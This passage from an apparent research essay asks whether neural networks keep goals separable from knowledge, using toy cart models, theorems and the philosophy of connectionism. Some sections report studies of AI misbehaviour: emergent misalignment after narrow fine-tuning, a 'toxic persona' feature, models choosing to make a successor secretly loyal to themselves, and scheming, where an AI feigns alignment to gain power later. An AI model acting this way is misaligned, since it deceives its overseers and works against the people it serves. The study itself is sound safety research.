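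Merging goals with facts makes a policy less flexible, because a policy learned for one reward may be useless for another. Training on a single reward can also narrow what the network knows. If the cart has only been rewarded for reaching the kitchen, its training never required the network to learn where the charging dock is, so changing the goal won't send the cart directly there. Even an explicit model of the world has this limitation to some extent because, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it needs to capture only the properties relevant to its intended purpose.

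A design that fully separates goals from knowledge has to store information its current goal doesn't need, in case another goal does, and it has to work out its actions afresh each time. Both are wasteful for a machine with one job. This is a good reason not to treat full separation as the default, but a weaker reason to think that capable systems will have no separation at all, because the waste shrinks as the number of jobs grows.

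Carlsmith makes a similar point about messy goal-directedness, his alternative to the goal slot. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, though the same rules would work badly in another market. Pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours heuristics, while pressure to adapt to many situations favours explicit reasoning. He places humans somewhere in the middle.

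Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job at a factory farm who are equal in intelligence and stamina. Bob is a soft-hearted advocate of animal rights who wants the job so that he can donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob would push the animals into their cages less roughly and would be distracted by horror and disgust. Carlsmith concludes that Bob's abilities and values are in some sense mixed together, since his compassion is tied to both.

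If an AI is built like Bob, changing what it pursues may also require changing many of its habits and patterns of attention. But the example is much more about performance than about knowledge. Bob presumably knows as well as Fred how to load a cage, and his distress depends on knowing what happens to the animals. Carlsmith mentions spies who work well in governments they despise. He also considers messy goal-directedness compatible with the usual worries about AI, because humans are messy and still seek power.

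### What varied tasks require

The idea that varied tasks favour separate knowledge has a mathematical counterpart. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent can reconstruct how its environment works from the agent's choices alone.

The proof uses either-or goals. If an agent can return to the doors after each attempt, we can ask it to open the left door 100 times and to commit beforehand, by its first action, to getting either at most *k* apples or more than *k*. If the door yields an apple with probability 0.8, a competent agent commits to "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" when *k* is around 80. The switching point reveals the probability, and repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete model.

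The theorem has several conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its probabilities must stay constant, and the agent must observe its full state. The agent must take its goal as an input and act without randomness. For every goal made up of at most *n* steps in sequence, where *n* is greater than 1, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in each reconstructed probability *P* is then at most

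√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.8 and an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible, this is about 0.06 with goals of 101 steps and 0.02 with goals of 1,001 steps.

The theorem doesn't apply to the agent with only two action values because its task takes one step. Richens and colleagues prove that when goals concern only the next step, no procedure can narrow down the environment's probabilities, even from an optimal policy. For example, opening the left door to get a fruit is correct whether the chances of finding one behind the left and right doors are 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.99 and 0.01.

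They also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error of the reconstructed model still fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Others have since relaxed the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act randomly and observe only part of their environment, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over a set of tests, and also shows that the kind of test matters. An agent that bets correctly on whether the left door will yield an apple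 makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.8. To distinguish the two, the test has to let the agent choose between the door and a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds. If the prize is an apple either way, the value of an apple cancels out, and the odds at which the agent switches depend only on its estimate of the door's probability. An agent competent at such choices must hold that estimate in some form that its taste for apples does not distort.

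Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or that the network has a separate part for it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem. Changing the goal would only mean looking in another column, but a broken lift would require corrections throughout the table.

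Another limit is that the "goal" the theorem varies is the task someone gives the agent. A cart that follows instructions keeps its knowledge when its destination changes, but its tendency to follow instructions may never have changed. If the question is whether the cart *cares* about what its users want, the relevant goal may be that tendency, which the theorem assumes.

### Why behaviour does not settle the split

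A policy can reveal the environment if the goal is known. Inferring the goal from the policy is harder, even if the environment is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer can predict what an agent would do in every situation. They treat this behaviour as the output of a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. The observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

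Any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner. For a cart that always drives to the kitchen, the candidates include:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well | Reaching the kitchen |
| Plans as badly as possible | Avoiding the kitchen |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine | None |
| Takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move that the cart in fact makes, 0 for any other |
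| Takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move that the cart in fact makes, 0 for any other |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the bottom three are among the simplest available, because a short program can produce each from the behaviour itself. The top two are about equally simple, since one is the other with two minus signs. Watching the agent in more environments would help if it were known to be rational, but an unknown planner may make different mistakes in each. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as reasonable planning or a plausible reward. People presumably share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

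A theorem by Leonard Savage assigns unique beliefs and utilities to anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, so classical decision theory seems to avoid the problem. Richens and colleagues object that fitting beliefs and utilities to an agent's behaviour doesn't show what the agent has learned, because random behaviour may also allow such a fit, as it does in inverse reinforcement learning.

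This result applies equally to a machine with a perfect goal slot, because the observer sees only behaviour, so it doesn't support the case for merged goals. With the two-door agent, even someone who could inspect every number inside it would not find a belief or a desire. Inspection does help when an agent stores its goals and knowledge separately, because someone can alter w, check that ψ has stayed the same, and see which choices change.

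### Goals that never vary

A network may also have a goal without having any feature for it. Suppose the cart computes the direction to the kitchen, x₁, and the direction to the dock, x₂, and steers by

steering = a x₁ + b x₂

In a cart that takes instructions, *a* and *b* are activations. They are (1, 0) when the instruction is to go to the kitchen and (0, 1) when it is to go to the dock, so a researcher could find them by comparing activations under the two instructions. In a cart that has only ever gone to the kitchen, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 can be fixed weights. No activation then represents "go to the kitchen", because the goal is the same for every input, and a probe for the goal would have only one label to learn from.

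Superposition concerns the directions of features in activation space, so it is not relevant to a goal of this kind. Even a goal feature that was always active at the same strength would make little difference, because a learned offset could replace it.

An implicit goal like this can still be separable from knowledge. Swapping the two weights sends the cart to the dock without changing its knowledge of either direction. This works only if the network still computes the direction to the dock, which training only on kitchen trips doesn't require. In other networks, the weights may hold merged quantities, like the two-door agent's 0.8, in which case this kind of swap is impossible.

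Nayebi gives a condition under which a network can't leave such a variable out. Suppose two *regimes* can look the same at the moment of choice but require opposite actions, as when someone told the cart its destination an hour ago. An agent that performs well in both must remember something that distinguishes them. If the right choice succeeds at least 80% of the time in one regime and at most 20% in the other, an agent with an average shortfall of 3% can confuse them in at most 8% of the comparisons. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

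This suggests that a large language model's current task, which varies constantly, should be much easier to find in its activations than any disposition that training has made the same in every conversation. Failing to find a goal feature is therefore poor evidence that a network has no goal.

### State representations shaped by goals

A more radical proposal is that goals determine how an agent divides up the world. Reinforcement learning normally takes a description of states as given and adds rewards to it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that description and evaluation may instead arise together from the agent's goal. The paper draws on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under one concept when they serve the same purpose. For example, very different objects count as cups to someone who wants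 to drink water.

In their formal version, a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. Equally preferred distributions form one *telic state*, so the states change with the goal. Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If all you want is to reach the park, the routes are equally good and form a single state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into two states, depending on whether they pass the café.

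Amir and colleagues cite evidence that brains work somewhat like this. Cells in the hippocampus over-represent goal locations, though they were once thought to provide a neutral map of places. Grid cells, which seemed to supply the map's coordinates, adapt to current goals. Some prefrontal regions carry information about value and the map together. Amir and colleagues predict that activity related to preference will always accompany and modulate the brain's representation of a task, though they call their predictions about the brain speculative.

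In the theory of Amir and colleagues, how an agent groups its experiences depends on its goal, but the knowledge it uses to group them can stay fixed when the goal changes. For simplicity, they assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquires one. The agent needs this model to regroup its experiences. For example, a walker who suddenly wants coffee can sort routes by whether they pass the café only if she already knows which ones do.

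The neural evidence is also compatible with a separable goal. Finding value and map information in the same region shows only that they share neurons, and a map that gives more space to goal locations can still be accurate about other places. The proposal is more convincing for an agent with little spare capacity, which may keep only the categories its current goal requires. A person who walked to the park every day without noticing the café would have to look for one if they later wanted coffee.

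## Training that changes goals and knowledge together

Developers usually change a model's goals by training it further, and rarely by editing its activations along a chosen direction. Further training changes weights that the network uses on many inputs. It may therefore change a goal and a fact together, even if someone could edit each one separately in the finished network.

### How one training step affects other inputs

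Suppose a layer with weights W turns an input x into an output Wx. Training measures the error with a loss, and the gradient g lists how fast the loss rises with each number in the output. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ

The output on another input x′ then changes by

ΔW x′ = −η g (x · x′)

If both inputs have length one, the change on x′ is the change on x multiplied by the overlap x · x′. An overlap of 0.5 transfers half of the change, 25 times as much as an overlap of 0.02.

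Training in one situation can change behavior in another even without mixed neurons. The delivery cart could have three neurons, one each for the kitchen goal, the broken lift and the low battery. Scaled to length one, the input "kitchen goal, lift broken" is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and "kitchen goal, battery low" is (0.71, 0, 0.71). Their overlap (dot product) is 0.5 because both contain the kitchen goal. Training that increases the cart's tendency to turn left in the first situation therefore increases it half as much in the second. Superposition adds small overlaps between inputs that have no features in common.

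Small transfers can add up. Suppose training changes the output by 1 on each of 400 inputs that are at right angles to one another, and each input overlaps with x′ by 0.02. The output on x′ changes by 8 if all the transfers have the same sign, but typically by only 0.4 if their signs are random. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) often involves making the same kind of change thousands of times, so transfers that all have the same sign are a real possibility.

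Whether the spillover reaches a particular fact also depends on how the network reads that fact. If a later layer reads it from the output along a direction r, the reading on x′ changes by

−η (g · r)(x · x′)

If the loss depends only on steering, and the outputs that steer the cart are separate from those that record the lift's condition, then g · r = 0 and the record does not change. In a deep network, training also adjusts earlier layers, whose outputs may affect both steering and the record, so g · r is unlikely to be exactly zero.

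Research on *knowledge editing*, which alters a model's weights to change individual facts, uses similar algebra. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows that interference between edits vanishes if the representations of the facts are perfectly orthogonal. Otherwise it accumulates linearly with the number of edits until the model fails. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) traces part of the interference to an average shared by the gradients of different edits, and subtracts that average to remove it. Both papers study how changing some facts disturbs others. The same formula would apply to a goal that disturbs a fact, but the papers don't show how large the overlaps would be in that case.

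### Insecure code and villains

Training can also spill over to behaviour that is related in meaning. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. A version trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

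Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to training on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

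Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, including bad ones. On their account, fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character because that makes those answers more likely, and this also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

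This explanation is compatible with the geometric one. Two inputs may overlap because their directions happen to lie close together, or because both activate the same character. We can use the meaning of the training data to predict where the spillover will go only if the overlap comes from a shared character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations on training and evaluation prompts within moderately to highly overlapping subspaces. This finding fits either explanation.

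These results concern what the models do and reveal much less about what they know. Wang and colleagues' main score counts malicious, illegal or unethical content, so it can't show whether knowledge changed. They did find that steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Those errors don't necessarily mean that the model had lost any facts, since a sarcastic character may give a wrong answer while knowing the right one.

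Schreiber and Goldstein measured coding skill as well as misalignment. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Where misalignment appeared, the models had learned, on average, 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before the misalignment became statistically detectable. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the task after 8 of 40 training steps without measurable misalignment. The test could have missed a small effect at that point, but this is good evidence that a model can learn the narrow task without most of the broader change.

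They also found that GPT-4o scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This too could mean either that the model had lost facts or that it was lying. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that evaluations can misclassify lost capability as misalignment. Its benchmark therefore measures capability, coherence and refusal alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour.

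### Training a model on what it takes to be false

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about knowledge in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on false but harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each subject, they sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. As the mathematics answers in the training data became more wrong, the share of the model's answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned rose from 4% to over 60%.

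They measured the models' knowledge in several ways. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. When the fine-tuned models answered freely, their answers were about as wrong as those in their training data, but when they had to choose between options, they still gave the true answer a higher probability. A linear probe for truthfulness gave an intermediate result. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe distinguished answers of that kind from true ones. So training changed what the models said much more than what they could recognise as true, though it probably changed their knowledge somewhat too.

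A second experiment changed one fact at a time. The researchers took 12 recent events whose true outcome the model clearly preferred, and wrote two sets of training data for each false outcome. One set asserted the false outcome without indicating that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which it was true, including the consequences. Models trained on either set asserted the false outcome, but training on the coherent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those whose activations still favoured the truth most strongly were the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and 0.77 on another set of questions, with a fact about Pluto as the one clear exception.

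Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment is caused by a mismatch between what a model asserts and what it represents as true. I think their result also fits the explanation in terms of characters. Training can make a false sentence more likely by changing the model's record of the fact, or by making the model play a character who says false things. A coherent story makes it easier to change the record. The two-door agent's behavior could also be explained by a change in either belief or desire, but here researchers can look inside the model to find out which has changed.

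The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two sets of training data differed in style as well as in how convincing they were. But these models' behavior changed most where the old belief was best preserved, which suggests that goals and knowledge need not change together by a fixed amount.

### Documents about how AIs behave

Sometimes the new facts are about AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AIs behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well. The documents included news articles, research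 papers and science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, it had to design its own successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
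|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on situations that the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect on situations the documents covered and none on the others. The researchers then gave all the models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on good examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

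Learning what AIs do thus changed how the models behaved when asked to act as an AI. Descriptions of AI behaviour are knowledge, so this is a clear case of coupling through meaning. Similarly, a cart could learn from a manual that delivery carts always avoid the kitchen, and start avoiding it without being rewarded.

Tice and colleagues also tested general knowledge. The model trained on ordinary text scored 53% on MMLU and 11% on PopQA, another test of factual recall. The model that saw good examples throughout training scored 51% and 10%. Some other abilities declined more, with accuracy on an easy science test falling from 85% to 74%. When the good examples came only near the end of training, MMLU accuracy fell to 47%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each condition had only one training run. The tests also weren't designed to measure the models' beliefs about AI,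 which the documents should have changed most.

### Do safety and general ability use different weights?

If training for safety changed one set of weight directions and training for ability changed another, developers could protect the first while adjusting the second. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for this separation in five small models from the Llama and Qwen families (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and ranked the directions of the difference by size. Earlier researchers had proposed that the largest of these directions form a "safety subspace".

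Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each weight change that lay in the supposed safety subspace improved mathematical performance and increased harmfulness more than keeping a randomly chosen part. The subspace therefore contained directions that strongly affect behaviour, whatever the behaviour is.

They also trained models on a data mixture that was one-fifth harmful. In the smallest Qwen model, this raised mathematics accuracy from 47% to about 60%, and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a five-point scale. Removing the supposed safety directions from the weight change lowered both scores. It lowered mathematics accuracy more sharply than removing random directions did, but didn't lower harmfulness any further.

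A third test compared the main subspaces of different weight changes. The change from training on harmful data overlapped more with the change from training on mathematics than with the reversal of safety training, although training on harmful data and reversing safety training should both make a model less safe. Activations showed a similar pattern. Harmful and harmless prompts activated broadly overlapping subspaces, and two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with the harmless set.

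This is good evidence against a simple partition of the weights. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because Ponkshe and colleagues measured mathematical skill, not factual recall. Their overlap measure also compares only the output directions of two weight changes, which correspond to g · r in the formula for spillover. It omits the other factor, x · x′, which concerns the inputs. Two changes could use the same output directions and still not interfere if the inputs they respond to are at right angles to each other.

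A shared subspace can also contain separate directions, as the cart's two-neuron plane contains both g and k. So the result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning made models accept harmful requests but barely changed their internal representations of harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues rule out a block of weights that holds only safety, at least for the methods they tried.

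### Training that localises what a network learns

Ordinary training lets every example adjust every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked parts of the gradient so that chosen examples updated only chosen parts of a network. In their simplest demonstration, a network had to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed images of 0 to 4 to the first half of the numbers and images of 5 to 9 to the second. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every lower digit.

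They also applied the method to goals, using an agent that could reach a diamond or a ghost in a 5 × 5 grid. Its network had a separate module for each goal and a gate that set how much each module contributed. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they let that episode update only the matching module and trained the gate to select it. After training, the agent went to diamonds when only the diamond module was used. This worked to some extent even when the researchers could identify the final square in just 1% of cases.

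This is the closest thing to a goal slot in these experiments, but it separates goals from each other more than from knowledge. Each module received the full state of the grid and had to learn how to navigate to its own target. If someone added a wall, both modules might need to learn about it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a refined version of this method to separate one body of knowledge from another. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Biology articles updated only the reserved parts. They switched those parts off for some of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Deleting the reserved parts after training removed much of the model's knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared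 with 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

The method still works when some of the data is unlabelled. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. The English parts of the network learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens. The unlabelled text still mostly updated the Spanish parts, because they were already good at predicting Spanish. This leakage decreased as models grew, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

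Localisation made the Wikipedia model worse on general topics, by about as much as training it with 5% less compute. In a virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues deleted the reserved neurons from a 700-million-parameter model, and its prediction error at first rose more on ordinary text than on text related to biological weapons. A little retraining on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After they then retrained the model on two examples of the removed material, its error was still 0.18 above its original level on that material and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. They add that the method is sensitive to which data and parts of the network one chooses.

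Applying it to goals and knowledge in general would be harder. An article about cells is easy to identify as biology, but when the cart takes the ramp to the kitchen, that action depends on both its destination and what it has recorded about the lift. Before routing that example to the goal alone, someone would have to decide which part of the error came from the goal.

### Coupling in training and separability afterwards

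How a network was trained doesn't determine what someone can change in it later. In the three-neuron cart, training on a broken lift also changed how the cart behaved when its battery was low. But each feature kept its own neuron, so someone could still switch off the kitchen goal in the finished layer without changing the other two readings.

Emergent misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Similar training on correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%. They didn't test whether this second round of training left the model's factual knowledge unchanged, so the results don't show whether its conduct changed independently of its knowledge.

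Coupled learning does count against using the goal-slot picture to predict what retraining will leave unchanged. Training a model to pursue a different goal may also change the rest of it, and updating its facts may change its conduct, so developers need to measure these effects after training.

Training can also leave goals and facts inseparable in the finished network. For example, a layer with too little capacity can merge the cart's dock goal with its low-battery feature. A fine-tuning run that changed both would look much the same from the outside whether it had merged them or changed two separate features at once. Telling these cases apart requires changing the goal in the finished network and checking whether the fact remains intact.

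## Which kind of entanglement the argument needs

The claim that a network has no goals separable from its knowledge can mean at least four things, and each needs a different premise:

| Conclusion | Weakest premise that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network has no goal module | The neurons that respond to the goal also respond to facts |
| Developers can't edit the goal cleanly | Conjunctive codes, strong interaction in later layers, or coupled learning |
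| There is no fact about what the system wants as opposed to what it believes | Goals and facts merge at every useful level of description |
| A system that knows what people value thereby cares about it | A dependable link from that knowledge to motivation, with the right sign |

Mixed neurons establish only the premise in the top row.

### No goal module

If a goal module is a group of neurons reserved for the goal, shared neurons rule it out by definition. But we can infer little about behaviour from this, because the delivery cart drives identically with its two-neuron layer, which has no goal module, and with the rotated version of that layer, which has one.

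Ordinary computers also scatter what they store. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a word processor that keeps the parts of one sentence at widely separated memory addresses. The sentence would be hard to find by inspecting the memory, but someone who knew the addresses could erase it and leave every other sentence intact.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow from linguistics a distinction between a goal's form, or how an agent represents it, and its content, or which behaviour it favours. For example, resolving to eat out less and resolving to cook at home more represent much the same goal in different ways. In reinforcement learning, Abel and Ho count the reward function as form and the ranking of policies it produces as content. Whether a network has a goal module is a question about form, so the answer doesn't settle which behaviour the network favours.

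A system can even have a goal that no reward function of the usual kind expresses. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem showing that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones don't correspond to any reward that depends only on the current state.

For example, suppose the cart always passes the same two junctions, and a route is acceptable if the cart turns the same way at both and unacceptable otherwise. Suppose also that each turn earns a reward that depends only on the junction and the turn. The two acceptable routes, left–left and right–right, then have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, left–right and right–left, so no choice of rewards can put both acceptable routes above both unacceptable ones. A researcher who searched this cart for a score that it maximises might find nothing, even though the cart reliably did what it was built to do.

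### Editing the goal cleanly

Whether developers can edit a goal cleanly depends on their tools and on how much disturbance they will tolerate. In the conjunctive four-neuron layer, adding one fixed vector can't change the goal cleanly, but swapping the right pairs of neurons can. Coupled learning is an obstacle for developers who rely on fine-tuning, even if the goal has a clean direction in the finished network. So the claim that particular tools fail in particular networks is well supported. But the third step of the argument from mixed neurons is that the goal *cannot* vary while the knowledge stays fixed, which would require every tool to fail.

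A system with the wrong goal would be no safer if developers couldn't change the goal without damaging the system's knowledge. Suppose a medical model pursues long conversations instead of its patients' health. If every attempt to change this also damages its medical knowledge, its developers have a reason to leave the goal alone. "It knows but does not care" would still describe the model, and the problem would be harder to fix.

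However, tangled goals might reduce the risk of *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training to gain power later. In a study of scheming, Carlsmith discusses how a small training update could turn an honest model with a clean goal slot into a schemer with all its abilities intact, while a messier model might need much more extensive changes.

Scheming may also require relatively clean goal-directedness. A schemer behaves well only because it calculates that doing so will serve its goals, and it has to be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Fixed habits of good behaviour lack this flexibility. Carlsmith offers these points tentatively, and they concern how likely one kind of bad goal is to arise. They are not a reason to think that a model with tangled goals would care about people.

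### Separate beliefs in distributed networks

Philosophers have debated a similar inference about beliefs since 1990, when Ramsey and colleagues argued that some neural networks are incompatible with propositional modularity. To illustrate this, they built a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a sentence such as "Dogs have fur", coded as 16 ones and zeros. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

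They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In older models of memory, each proposition has its own labelled node, so you can add or remove a proposition without changing the rest. The two neural networks differed in many places, and no part of the second corresponded to the belief that fish have eggs. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped cause one of the network's answers.

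We ordinarily expect such questions to have answers. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. We assume that he used one or both of these beliefs, and that there is a fact about which.

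Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap in Ramsey and colleagues' argument, and the argument from mixed neurons has the same gap. Ramsey and colleagues move from the premise that no distinct part of the network represents a given proposition to the conclusion that the network's representation of it plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation must occupy a distinct part to have effects, and they don't argue for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even though the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

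A toy case shows how two facts can share every weight and still have separate effects. Let the cart have one output unit with two weights, where an output of 1 means "left" and −1 means "right". The question "Where is the kitchen?" has the input vector (0.6, 0.8), and "Where is the dock?" has (0.8, −0.6). The kitchen is on the left and the dock is on the right. To store both facts, we add the kitchen question's vector to the weights and subtract the dock question's vector, which gives (−0.2, 1.4). To remove the kitchen fact, we subtract its vector again:

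| Stored facts | Weights | Answer about the kitchen | Answer about the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | −1 |
| Dock only | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −1 |

Removing one fact changes both weights but leaves the other fact intact. We can also tell which fact produced the output. When someone asks about the kitchen, the kitchen fact contributes 1 to the output and the dock fact contributes 0.

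The example uses weights because Ramsey and colleagues reject the idea that beliefs are patterns of activation. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern lasts only as long as its input. They also admit that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks like theirs had a hidden discrete code, but they say critics must show that this is likely, not merely possible. The cart shows only that it is possible. Their own network passes 16 judgements through four non-linear units, and there is no guarantee that one judgement could be removed as neatly.

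Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, present their own concrete counterexample. They attribute to Ramsey and colleagues the idea that when the nodes and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation they encode is active too. Egan reports that in Forster and Saidel's simple network, one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network. Ramsey replied that the model's discrete features are not truly distributed and its distributed features are not truly discrete. The cart's kitchen fact seems to be both discrete and distributed, since it is one direction in the space of weights and uses both weights.

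According to Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Andy Clark held that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test doesn't require locating beliefs. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help does so because they believe there has been a crash, not because they believe cats have fur.

Stich objects that the test fails when a second belief would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief that the train was cancelled, but without it would have remembered that the hotel was closed and concluded the same thing. Losing the belief about the train would not have changed his conclusion, although that belief caused it.

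This is a good objection to Clark's simple test, but researchers can rerun the same input on an artificial network with the belief deleted and the backup route held at its original values, so that the backup doesn't take over.

The same difficulty affects motives. A model may tell the truth because it values honesty or because it expects someone to check. If either motive can take over when the other is removed, removing one will not show which the model was acting on.

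### Beliefs as a group and goals as a group

The network that Ramsey and colleagues built can't show that their argument extends to desires, because it only classifies sentences and has nothing resembling a desire. Separating goals from knowledge is also much easier than separating every belief from every other.

We can see this by altering their own network. If its output unit uses the usual S-shaped (logistic) function, reversing the signs of that unit's incoming weights and bias turns every output *p* into 1 − *p*. The network now rates "Dogs have fur" as false and "Fish have legs" as true. What it has learned about animals is still in the connections to the hidden units, as tangled as before. Reversing answers is at most a very simple goal, but the change shows that how a network uses its knowledge can vary freely even when that knowledge is impossible to take apart item by item.

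The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism mentions another reply to Ramsey and colleagues. Their network passes information in only one direction, and critics consider such networks too weak to explain even short-term memory, so these networks may tell us little about human minds. This reply doesn't help with AI, because an AI's network is the system in question, not a model of a person.

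### When nothing separates wanting from believing

An agent that stores only action values, like the one with two doors, shows that when goals and facts are merged, there can be no answer to what the agent wants as opposed to what it believes. To show this about a large network, one would have to find goals and facts merged at every useful level of description. These levels include directions in a layer, computations across several layers, and behaviour across many situations, as well as individual neurons.

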